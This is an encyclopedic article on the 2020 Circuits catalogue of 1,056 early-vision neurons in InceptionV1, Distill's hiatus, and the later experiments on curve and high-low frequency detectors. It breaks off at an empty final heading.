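# The catalogue of early-vision neurons in InceptionV1 and its later reassessment

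## InceptionV1, the Circuits project and the journal Distill

The catalogue of early-vision neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, classifies the network's first 1,056 neurons. Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI published it in 2020 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. A neural network learns from examples, and nobody specifies in advance what its neurons should detect. The six researchers examined each neuron in the first five layers, worked out what it appeared to respond to, and sorted the neurons into families such as edge, curve and boundary detectors. Their work belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Other researchers have since tested parts of the catalogue or analysed the same layers by different methods, and some of the results cast doubt on whether single neurons were the right unit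 to describe.

### The network

InceptionV1 is also called GoogLeNet, the team name its makers, most of them at Google, chose for the 2014 ImageNet challenge. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, after training on about 1.2 million labelled images. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reported first place with a top-5 error of 6.67 percent, meaning that the right category was missing from the program's five best guesses for about one image in fifteen. That score came from averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. A single network with a single crop had an error of 10.07 percent. The Circuits researchers later analysed a single network, not the group of seven.

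An image enters InceptionV1 as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. It then passes through 22 layers of learned computation, most of them convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small window across the grid. At every position, a neuron multiplies each number in the window by a weight, which is a number that training has set, and adds up the products. Inputs with positive weights push the sum up and inputs with negative weights pull it down. In the first layer the window covers 7 by 7 pixels with three colour values each, so one neuron has 147 such weights. The sum then goes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs x and weights w, the neuron's response (its activation) is

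a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is a constant that the network also learns.

The weights stay the same as the window moves. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes this as running the same neurons on each patch of the previous layer, hundreds of times per image. In this literature, "neuron" therefore usually means a whole channel, which is one set of weights applied at every position. For example, a vertical-edge detector counts as one neuron even though it can respond to edges in both the top left corner and the bottom right.

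Later layers take the responses of earlier layers as their input, so they can pick out arrangements of simpler patterns. After the first few layers the network consists of blocks called Inception modules. Each module runs windows of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 side by side, along with a branch that first takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and stacks all the results into one layer. To save computation, a 1 by 1 convolution shrinks the number of channels before the larger windows. The catalogue stops after the second of these modules. The channel counts that Szegedy and colleagues give for the five layers add up to exactly 1,056:

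| Layer | Window | Positions per image | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | Inception module | 28×28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | Inception module | 28×28 | 480 |

The Circuits project counted around 10,000 neurons in the whole network, so the catalogue covers about a tenth of them. In mixed3b, the last layer it covers, Carter and colleagues found mostly textures and simple patterns. Recognisable things such as eyes, leaves and water appear around the middle of the network, and the features in the last layers closely resemble the 1,000 categories.

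### Two ways of looking at a neuron

The weights of a first-layer neuron connect directly to pixels, so a researcher can draw them as a small coloured picture. Deeper in the network, the weights connect to other neurons and are hard to interpret without knowing what those neurons detect. The Circuits researchers relied on two kinds of picture at first.

Dataset examples are the simpler kind. A researcher runs a large collection of real images through the network, records how strongly the neuron responds to each, and looks at the images or crops that produce the strongest responses. Images that produce a middling response are also worth looking at.

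Feature visualization instead generates an image that excites the neuron. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start with random noise, calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's response, adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Without further constraints, this produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. One can constrain the result by penalising fine detail, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image a little before every step so that only patterns robust to such changes survive. One can also use a learned model of what natural images look like, but then one no longer knows which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the model.

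Dataset examples and synthetic images each cover a weakness of the other. A real photograph contains many things at once, so a neuron that seems to respond to an object may be responding to something that often appears with it. Everything in a synthetic image is there because it raised the neuron's response. But optimization usually yields a single extreme example, which may show only part of what the neuron responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a neuron in layer mixed4a whose visualization, with two eyes and downward curves, suggested the top of a dog's head. They then generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all showed fur. Dataset examples also pointed to fur, and included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

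### The Circuits project and its three claims

The Circuits project set out to reverse engineer a single network, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron and connection by connection. It aimed to recover from the weights the procedure that training had produced, whereas much interpretability research looks for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. The project ran in Distill as a "thread", a series of short articles with room for comments by outside experts. Anyone could take part by joining its Slack channel. The organisers presented the articles as early-stage, exploratory research. Authors already in the thread decided what else to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in if they disagreed.

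In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, published on 10 March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they explicitly called speculative. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, on how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong version of what they believed, even at the risk of being wrong.

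The claim about features is that they are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that they correspond to directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If the activations at some position are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, then a direction with coefficients v₁, v₂, …, vₙ has the value

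v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

A single neuron is the linear combination in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0, so the claim did not require every feature to have its own neuron. Olah and colleagues wrote that they often found individual neurons most helpful to talk about, but that other combinations sometimes work better. They were thinking mainly of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

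Doubts about the neuron as a unit of meaning were older than the Circuits project. More than two years earlier, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had shown a neuron that responded to both animal faces and car bodies, and concluded that neurons might not be the right units. They also found that many random directions seemed interpretable, though at a lower rate than single neurons, which matched an earlier comparison by other researchers. The difference is a decent reason to start with neurons, but the evidence is loose, since the 2017 article reports it from experience and gives no count. Carter and colleagues were more sceptical. They held that the network rarely uses neurons in isolation, and compared neurons to letters, which teach us less about English than words do.

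Olah and colleagues claimed that weights connect features into small, understandable subnetworks called circuits. Where a layer uses a 5 by 5 window, the connection between two neurons is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, showing where an earlier feature must appear to excite or inhibit the later one. The definition also covers combinations of neurons, or directions, because the weight between two directions can be calculated from the weights between their component neurons. The method is approximate for the larger windows in Inception modules, which follow a step that reduces the number of channels. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two steps together, which ignores the ReLU in between. They argued that claims about circuits are at least testable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

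Their remaining claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. They had the least evidence for this claim and described that evidence as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a change from coarse to fine texture, in the vision networks AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, the project could continue on a smaller scale, but researchers would have to study a handful of important models one at a time.

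The essay relies on a few worked examples, chosen because they illustrate its claims well. Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and were persuaded that most were understandable, but readers could not check this from the essay alone. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the thread, explains why this matters. It says that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to completely reverse engineering neural networks, but it acknowledges that not every neuron is meaningful.

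### Distill and its hiatus

Distill began informally in 2016 and launched as a journal in March 2017. The launch notice, Y Combinator's *Distill*, names as founding editors Olah and Shan Carter, then both at Google Brain, who also co-wrote the catalogue. They wanted a place to publish research that does not fit into a PDF, such as interactive diagrams and long visual explanations. Such work tended to receive no academic credit, so Distill offered the usual features of a journal. According to its guide for authors, articles went through peer review, carried permanent identifiers and appeared in Google Scholar, and a good article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

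The format suited the Circuits project, whose articles consist largely of pictures that readers can click through, but it made a lot of work for the editors. In an update after the first year or so, Distill (2018) reported twelve published papers, more than a million readers, and editors who were spending 20 to 80 hours on mentoring for a single article. The editors were all volunteers with research jobs, and they had far more work than they could handle. The journal responded by dropping its mentorship policy and setting rules for bringing in outside editors when there was a conflict of interest.

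On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might be extended indefinitely. The editors wrote that several volunteers were burned out. They had given some early articles more than 50 hours of help, about as much work as writing a short article themselves, and as they tired, their reviews became slow and ordinary. Mentoring authors also conflicted with judging their work. An editor who had championed an author for months still had to accept or reject the article, and editors sometimes helped so much that they were effectively co-authors, who could hardly judge the article independently.

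Few people had both the scientific and the design skills to produce Distill articles, and many of those who did were the journal's editors. Critics took the editors' own articles as a sign of corruption, and the journal held back several that it thought valuable. The Circuits thread could draw the same suspicion because Olah and Carter, both editors, co-wrote it, although Distill's rules barred editors from any role in reviewing their own papers.

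The most fundamental reason was that the editors had changed their minds about journals. Distill's founders had expected a journal to win recognition for unconventional work and so encourage more of it. By 2021 the editors no longer believed either. They thought that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would not be persuaded by a journal's name. Authors were held back by the amount of work and the rare mix of skills required. The editors recommended self-publication for most articles. They considered handing Distill to others but decided to preserve what they had made.

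All of these reasons are editorial. Olah and Nick Cammarata, another author of the catalogue, helped draft the announcement, which does not mention polysemantic neurons or any failure of the Circuits research. Threads already published could continue. *Distilling Research at Scale*, an outside account by Oderinwale (2025), also attributes the journal's end largely to burnout, and points out that each article needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer.

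Papers already under review could still be published, and Distill's list of articles shows two introductions to graph neural networks above the hiatus notice. The article just below the notice is "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks", whose eight authors include all six who wrote the catalogue. Olah went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, a career that Jay (2026), in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*, traces back to his early blog. Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish on their own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, the kind of self-publication that Distill's editors had recommended. In November 2026, Distill's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, still described it as a journal that "operated 2016-2021" and is now on indefinite hiatus.

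## The catalogue of 1,056 neurons

The catalogue grew out of Chris Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1. Olah drafted the text, drawing on what the rest of the OpenAI team had learned about particular neurons, and the team released the finished classification as publicly downloadable data files. The work is mainly observational. Experiments to test the labels appeared in separate articles and covered only a few families.

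### How the researchers sorted the neurons

Besides feature visualizations and dataset examples, the researchers studied each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The incoming weights show which simpler detectors a neuron combines, and the outgoing weights show how the next layer uses it. A neuron can have hundreds of inputs, so the researchers ranked connections by strength. For connections made up of a grid of weights, they used the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the online article, clicking on a neuron shows its 50 strongest connections to the previous layer and its 50 strongest to the next, so readers concerned that the article presents only tidy circuits can look at others.

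The feature visualizations also served as names. Few people can remember hundreds of labels like "mixed3a 136", so the authors represented each neuron by its picture, much as a programmer gives a variable a meaningful name. They did not intend the picture to capture everything the neuron does.

The team devoted whole articles to some neurons but labelled many others after only "a few minutes of cursory investigation". They described the families as ad hoc. They suspected that some were "real", but many others were categories of convenience or ones in which they had little confidence. The families were mainly meant to help researchers navigate the network.

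To defend sorting things without a theory, the authors pointed to Dmitri Mendeleev, who is said to have discovered the periodic table by writing each element on a card and trying out arrangements, though they acknowledged that some historians doubt this story. They added that biologists classified species long before genetics and the theory of evolution explained the classes. But Mendeleev's table also had gaps that chemists later filled with newly discovered elements, whereas the catalogue makes no comparable predictions. The authors left open whether a similar table of visual features exists.

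Many families do have a regular structure. As Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, explain, their members are often copies of one detector at different angles, in different colours or at different sizes. The mathematical term for this regularity is equivariance:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is an image patch, f(x) is the list of responses from the neurons in a family, and g is a transformation such as a rotation. For example, if the family has ten curve detectors with orientations spaced evenly around the circle, and g is a rotation of 36 degrees, then rotating the image patch gives roughly the same list as keeping the original patch and shifting each response to the next neuron.

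Colour-contrast detectors vary in both angle and hue. If a detector responds to blue on the left and yellow on the right, swapping the two hues has the same effect as rotating it by 180 degrees, so these families contain only half as many distinct detectors as the number of hues times the number of angles. Some families in the catalogue lack variants that one would expect.

### The first three layers

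Most of the 64 neurons in conv2d0, the first layer, are Gabor filters, which respond to edges at one angle, or colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. The newsletter *Dynamically Typed* gives their combined share as 85 percent, or about 54 neurons. Researchers already knew that these two kinds of detector dominate the first layer of image networks.

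InceptionV1's first-layer features are unusually messy. The authors guessed that the training signal had not reached the earliest layers very well. The network predates batch normalization, which rescales activity inside a network during training, and the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Both make deep networks easier to train. A later version of InceptionV1, known as TF-Slim, uses batch normalization and has cleaner first-layer weights. That fits the guess, but the authors did not retrain the original network to test it and wrote that they had no way of knowing whether it was right.

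The next layer, conv2d1, also has 64 neurons. Its window covers a single position, so each neuron has one weight for each neuron in conv2d0. The layer's best-understood family is the complex Gabors, which detect an edge regardless of which side is darker. They can do this because the Gabor filters in conv2d0 nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other.

A toy example with two pixels shows why the pairs matter. Suppose a filter gives the left pixel a weight of −1 and the right pixel a weight of +1, so that its sum s is the right brightness minus the left. If the left pixel has brightness 1 and the right pixel has brightness 4, then s = 3. If the two pixels trade places, s = −3, the ReLU turns the negative number into zero, and the filter misses the edge. Its partner has weights of +1 and −1, computes −s, and catches the edge that the first filter missed. A complex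 Gabor adds the two responses:

ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|

For s = 3 the total is 3 + 0, and for s = −3 it is 0 + 3, so the response is 3 either way. A uniform patch gives zero. The formula |s| is an idealization, because the weights of real complex Gabors are not perfectly equal, and these neurons also combine filters with similar angles, which makes the exact position of the edge matter less. Neuroscientists use the name "complex cells" for cells in the visual system that behave similarly. The catalogue calls the arrangement a "union over cases", because any one of several patterns is enough to excite the neuron. The rest of the layer includes colour-contrast detectors that tolerate more variation, edge-like detectors that respond to a wider range of angles, and detectors for coarser patterns.

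The 192 neurons of conv2d2 each have a window of 3 by 3 positions, so they can respond to spatial arrangements of edges. About a quarter (roughly 48) are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to the short stripes of a Gabor filter. Others detect tiny curves, corners or diverging lines, and one detects very small circles.

The circle detector and the diverging-line detector use almost the same parts. The circle detector has positive weights for edges at right angles to lines running outward from the centre of the window, while the diverging-line detector has positive weights for edges that run along those lines. These early shape detectors are crude and still respond moderately to incomplete shapes.

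Much of the rest of conv2d2 detects textures and colours. Some neurons respond to hatching or to fine or coarse patterns, and a handful respond to different textures on different sides. Colour centre-surround detectors respond to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it. Olah and colleagues show how the network can build such a detector from a ring of colour-contrast detectors, each with, for example, its green side facing inward and its purple side facing outward.

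### Shapes, textures and boundaries

The appendix to the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* introduced the next two layers as layers of textures, which became more complex in mixed3b but stayed very local. The catalogue describes much more variety in these layers.

Fifteen of the 256 neurons in mixed3a respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. This contrast often occurs where a sharply focused object stands in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) says that the team found these neurons while systematically characterizing the early layers, and that nobody would have expected them beforehand. This is a strong argument for looking at every neuron, because a researcher who searched only for a prepared list of features would probably have missed them.

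Detectors for black and white also first appear in mixed3a. Earlier colour detectors mostly compare one hue with its opposite, but from this layer on, many compare a colour with the absence of colour. The circuit behind the black-and-white detector is simple. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours, so it computes roughly

NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …)

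The responses of earlier neurons are never negative, so negative weights can only lower the sum. Something else, such as the constant b or some smaller positive weights, has to raise it above zero when no colour is present. In an invented example with two colour inputs, c₁ and c₂, a weight of −2 for each, and a constant of 1, the response is max(0, 1 − 2c₁ − 2c₂).

| Colour 1 (c₁) | Colour 2 (c₂) | Sum before the ReLU | Response |
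|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −2.2 | 0 |

Either colour alone can silence the neuron, as in the logical formula, but a faint tint only weakens its response. The authors suggest that detecting greyscale images may help the network because some ImageNet categories contain more of them than others. They mention another neuron that detects black-and-white portraits.

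The shapes in mixed3a are more elaborate than those in conv2d2. Small-circle and eye detectors combine early curves with the primitive circle detector from the previous layer. Triangle detectors combine lines in different positions. Their visualizations can look like triangles, but the name may be misleading, because the next layer often seems to use these neurons simply to detect several edges at once, or together with many others to detect convex boundaries.

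The 480 neurons of mixed3b range from simple colour detectors to crude detectors for very small heads. The most striking new family detects boundaries between objects. These neurons look like ordinary edge or curve detectors in visualizations, but their incoming weights show that they combine several signs that one object has ended and another has begun. For example, mixed3b 345, which detects vertical boundaries, is excited by edges, changes of colour, the ends of lines and changes between fine and coarse texture. It responds about equally whichever side has the finer texture, just as a complex Gabor responds whichever side is darker. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranks mixed3b neurons by the strength of their connections to the fifteen texture-change detectors, and eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries of some sort.

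Another large group in mixed3b is based on curves. It includes full curve detectors and detectors for circles, spirals, S-shapes, divots (sharp curves that stick out) and what the authors call evolutes, in which curves face away from the middle. The network reuses the same pattern of weights at several sizes. Small curves form a small circle in mixed3a, and large curves from mixed3b form a large circle in the next layer, which the catalogue doesn't cover.

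Fur detectors respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, like hair on a head. They combine simpler fur-like textures from mixed3a, arranged to converge. The authors thought this family might be quite specific to ImageNet, which contains many images of dogs.

Many other neurons in mixed3b fit no neat category. Some seem to be a step toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. The authors found these neurons frustrating, because they are too complex to describe as a simple pattern but not specific enough to name after an object. The difficulty is a problem for the whole approach, because it may arise from trying to describe single neurons at all.

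### Comparison with automatic labels

Network Dissection, or Net Dissect, labels neurons automatically. It uses images in which people have marked where concepts such as sky, cats or striped textures appear. The method finds the regions where a neuron responds strongly, compares them with the marked regions for each concept, and picks the concept that matches best. It scores each match by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together.

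Scores can be low, especially in early layers. MIT CSAIL published results for another network whose first layer has 96 neurons, and only 13 of them reached the threshold of 0.04. The program labelled one of those 13 neurons "sky" with a score of 0.06, meaning that the overlap made up 6 percent of the combined area. A first-layer neuron responds to a tiny patch of pixels, so this one probably responds to a colour or smooth gradient that is common in skies rather than to the sky itself.

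"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" reports the same kind of problem in mixed3b. Net Dissect weakly matched many apparent detectors for curves, divots, boundaries or eyes to something else, often an object that such an early layer could hardly detect. It matched neuron 372 most closely with cats, but the neuron appeared to respond to left-pointing whiskers in its dataset examples. Both observations can be true, since a whisker detector will respond to many photographs of cats.

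An automatic method applies the same rule to every neuron, whatever the researcher hopes to find. But it can only choose from the concepts that people have marked, and it can mistake a part for the whole object. The whisker label is more plausible than the cat label for such an early layer, but it also depends on human judgement. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" does not report how often another person, sorting the same neurons independently, would have chosen the same families.

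### OpenAI Microscope

Outside researchers could check some of these judgements with Microscope, a website that OpenAI launched in April 2020. It covered every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine image networks, including InceptionV1 (OpenAI's *Microscope* announcement gives both numbers). According to InfoQ (2020), the site showed feature visualizations, images that made a neuron respond strongly, and plots of responses to families of synthetic images.

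Anyone with the right software could already make the visualizations, but doing so for whole networks could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. Microscope cut the time needed to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds. It also gave every neuron its own link, so if a researcher claimed that a certain neuron detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, others could open all three and check. The links also showed which network a claim was about, since several versions of InceptionV1 were in use. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) quotes the site's aim of providing "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparisons.

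Microscope made it easier to dispute a label, but sceptics who used it mostly saw the same kinds of picture as the original researchers. An independent site for InceptionV1 offers a similar view. Its page *conv2d0 · Channel 0* has places for one synthetic image and the ten ImageNet images that excite the neuron most, with an explicit warning that such pictures are evidence, "not definitive semantic labels".

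### What sorting by inspection can show

Olah and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* that feature visualizations and dataset examples together already make quite a strong case for what a neuron detects. But they listed seven kinds of evidence for their curve detectors, and the catalogue's routine covers only four: the two kinds of picture and the two readings of the weights. The other three are responses to specially drawn images, the effect of rotating real images, and a detector rebuilt with weights set by hand. These take more work than a few minutes per neuron allows.

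Quick inspection is most likely to miss weaker or rarer responses. If a neuron responds very strongly to curves and moderately to something unrelated, the ten images that activate it most may all show curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which re-examines these layers with newer methods, therefore samples images across the whole range of responses.

In slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 percent coverage in early vision. The slides do not define coverage, but if it means the share of neurons, around 200 of the 1,056 lack a good explanation. The estimate comes from the people who sorted the neurons.

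The authors asked whether their families reflect real clusters of features or a taxonomy that is helpful to humans "but is ultimately somewhat arbitrary". The best evidence that some families are real comes from the network's layout. Within an Inception module, the neurons in one branch cannot use what the other branches compute until the next layer. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found that all nine black-and-white versus colour detectors in mixed3a were in one branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons were in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the odds of the whole family being in that branch would be less than one in 100 million for the colour family and less than one in 10²⁰ for the curves.

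A second alternative, besides random placement, is that the 5 by 5 window used by both branches might suit certain features better. Voss and colleagues replied that window size alone cannot explain why one branch specializes in colour and the other in curves, since the two layers are adjacent and contain fairly similar features.

Another test came from a network that Olah and colleagues trained for their article on equivariance. They forced half of its neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies, so the rotation itself is not evidence. But they did not choose what the neurons would detect, and the network learned counterparts of mixed3b's curve, boundary, divot and fur families. The researchers matched the families by eye, and the network classified images very poorly because they had not tried to tune it. Both tests support only the families with the clearest structure, not the categories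 of convenience, and neither explains the mixed3b neurons that nobody could describe.

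## Experiments on curve detectors and tests with human viewers

The Circuits researchers studied the ten curve detectors of mixed3b more closely than any other family in the catalogue. They chose them because curves are only slightly more complex than the edges that earlier layers detect, and because a computer can draw as many curves as an experiment needs. They hoped to persuade sceptics that at least these neurons have a clear meaning, or to find out exactly where they disagreed. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

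### Four claims about ten neurons

The researchers separated four claims that people might mean by calling a neuron a curve detector. Causality means that the neuron responds to curves themselves rather than to something that often appears alongside them. Generality means that it responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their size, colour or texture. Purity means that it has no meaningful second function. The family claim is that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

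Many of the photographs that most excite mixed3b 379, one of the ten curve detectors, show clocks, so dataset examples alone cannot settle whether curves or clocks cause it to fire. Feature visualization is evidence for curves, because it produces them even when the researchers reward varied images. Drawings are a more direct test, since a plain arc contains no clock. Simple drawn curves pushed the responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for real images, and the most effective drawings matched the neuron's feature visualization in orientation and curvature.

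The drawings also tested how general the detectors were. They responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and changes in colour or filling made little difference. Straight edges within a narrow band of orientations partially activated them, which raised the possibility that they respond to any shape with the right slant. The researchers therefore drew angles made of two straight lines. An angle activated a detector somewhat when one line lay along its preferred curve, and more when both lines fitted the curve. When the researchers rounded off the corner in steps, the strongest response rose with each step.

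The same drawings showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the response by several standard deviations. The researchers called the detectors fragile and reported the same problem in other families, as early as the Gabor filters of conv2d1. The label "curve detector" therefore describes the overall trend well but is not a reliable guide to the response to a particular drawing.

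The purity test measured how mixed3b 379 responds to ordinary photographs. The neuron fires in only 11 percent of cases, and strong responses are far rarer than weak ones. The sample of more than 800 images therefore included equal numbers from successive bands of activation, so that strong responses were well represented. Without seeing how strongly each image had excited the neuron, Nick Cammarata sorted them by hand into four groups: curves close to the neuron's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

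The groups separated fairly cleanly by activation, but many images that excited the neuron ended up in the group without a curve. Cammarata had found faint curves hard to judge because hours of looking at curves produced afterimages. The researchers then traced which mixed3a neurons had caused each response and synthesized a picture from those contributions. Many of the pictures showed subtle curves that Cammarata had missed, and the researchers suggested that the neuron was better at finding curves than a person. The pictures are weaker evidence than the blind sorting because they come from the network's own responses. They show what drove the neuron but don't independently confirm what the photograph contains. The sorting relied on one person, who was also one of the researchers.

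Another difficulty was that, when the researchers weighted the images by how often each level of activation occurs, most of those labelled as curves fell where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. Weak and absent responses are so much more common than strong ones that even a small rate of labelling errors among them outweighs all the strong responses.

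They proposed contribution to expected value as a better measure of what matters to the network. The expected value is the neuron's average response, and each activation level a contributes

a × p(a)

to it, where p(a) is how often that level occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron gives 0 for 890 out of 1,000 image crops, 10 for another 100, and 200 for the last 10. The ten strong responses are only 9 percent of the cases in which it fires, but they supply 2,000 of the total output of 3,000, or two-thirds. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the contribution for mixed3b 379. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors or to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. If they were right, the neuron is nearly pure, but the blind labels alone leave close to half of its output unexplained.

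To test the claim that the neurons form a family, the researchers rotated real images and recorded the responses of all ten. Each neuron's response rose and fell smoothly around a preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started. The ten neurons left some gaps between orientations, which "double curve" detectors with two preferred orientations help fill.

Curve detectors also appear in neighbouring layers. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which the mixed3b neurons do not. In mixed4a, the layer just after those in the catalogue, neuron 406 looks like a detector for upward curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. Its dataset examples show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the researchers preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They used it as an example of how subjective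 such labels can be.

### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

To test whether they understood how InceptionV1 computes curves, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built curve detectors themselves in a small network. One of them set the weights by hand without consulting the original ones. Gabor filters feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and small curves, which feed into full curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights lie along the shape that the next neuron should detect, so a curve detector adds up short pieces arranged along an arc.

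The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but there is much less to understand because the members of each family are rotated copies of one detector.

The artificial neurons approximated the natural ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but were less reliable when colour and texture changed. They therefore show that the proposed procedure is enough to detect curves, and that the researchers had understood its main steps. However, they lack part of what makes the natural detectors general, and drawn curves are the inputs on which a simplified copy should do best.

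### A less expected family

Curve detectors are an easy case in one respect, since neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, were a test of whether the same methods work for a feature nobody had predicted. The researchers drew patterns with a different frequency on each side and varied their orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. In real images, the neurons responded even to the text of a watermark, so they do not simply detect object boundaries.

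The weights explained how the network builds them. Every detector in the family draws on the same two groups of conv2d2 neurons, one for generally fine textures and one for generally coarse ones. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* extracts the groups with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights by a few simple patterns. For one detector, the weight from neuron c at position p in the window is roughly

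W(c, p) ≈ h(c) × s(p) + l(c) × t(p)

The nonnegative numbers h(c) and l(c) are neuron c's shares in the fine and coarse groups. The numbers s(p) and t(p) can have either sign and show where each group excites or inhibits the detector. The two spatial patterns are nearly opposite, with coarse texture inhibiting the detector where fine texture excites it. When the researchers showed the network patterns with a single frequency, the fine group responded to fine patterns and the coarse group to coarse ones, as expected, and orientation had little effect on either group.

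This result complicates using the neuron as the unit of description, because the curve detectors are single neurons but the parts that explain them are weighted combinations of neurons. The five largest shares in the fine-texture group range from 0.55 to 0.93, so no single conv2d2 neuron represents "fine texture". The simplest account of the circuit uses both neurons and directions.

### Other networks and animal brains

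The claim of universality was already based on finding both families in several networks. When the Circuits researchers looked more closely at high-low frequency detectors, they found them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network. These were individual neurons, not combinations chosen to imitate the originals. If the choice of neuron were arbitrary, there would be little reason to expect the same feature to have its own neuron in separate networks. The evidence remains anecdotal, because the researchers looked for families they already knew and did not measure how much of each network's early vision matched InceptionV1's.

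Comparisons with animal neurons began before the Circuits project. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, studied the neurons of an image classifier as a physiologist studies brain cells. Many were selective for the curvature of a boundary wherever it appeared, approaching the behaviour of cells in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system. The Circuits researchers noted another resemblance. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond slightly more strongly when small lines stick out at right angles to the curve, an effect the researchers called combing and could not explain. Another team had synthesized images to activate a V4 cell in a macaque, and one of the most effective was a circular shape with lines protruding from it.

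Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) later found a parallel to high-low frequency detectors in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, they recorded thousands of neurons in the first cortical area for vision while mice looked at photographs. They trained a network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to synthesize 20 images per neuron, as different from one another as possible but all predicted to excite it strongly. They then showed the images to the same mice. The synthesized images drove the neurons to about 75 percent of their response to the single best image, compared with a predicted 85 percent.

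Many of the mouse neurons responded to almost any crop of a certain texture in one part of their visual field and to a fixed pattern in the other. In about 77 percent of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail. Ding and colleagues wrote that this arrangement "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may help mice find the boundaries of objects. However, InceptionV1's detectors combine two general textures rather than a texture and a fixed pattern, and they are a small family, whereas the preference in mice was widespread. The strongest evidence about boundaries also comes from the predictive network's responses to artificial images, not from recordings.

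### Can other people predict what a neuron responds to?

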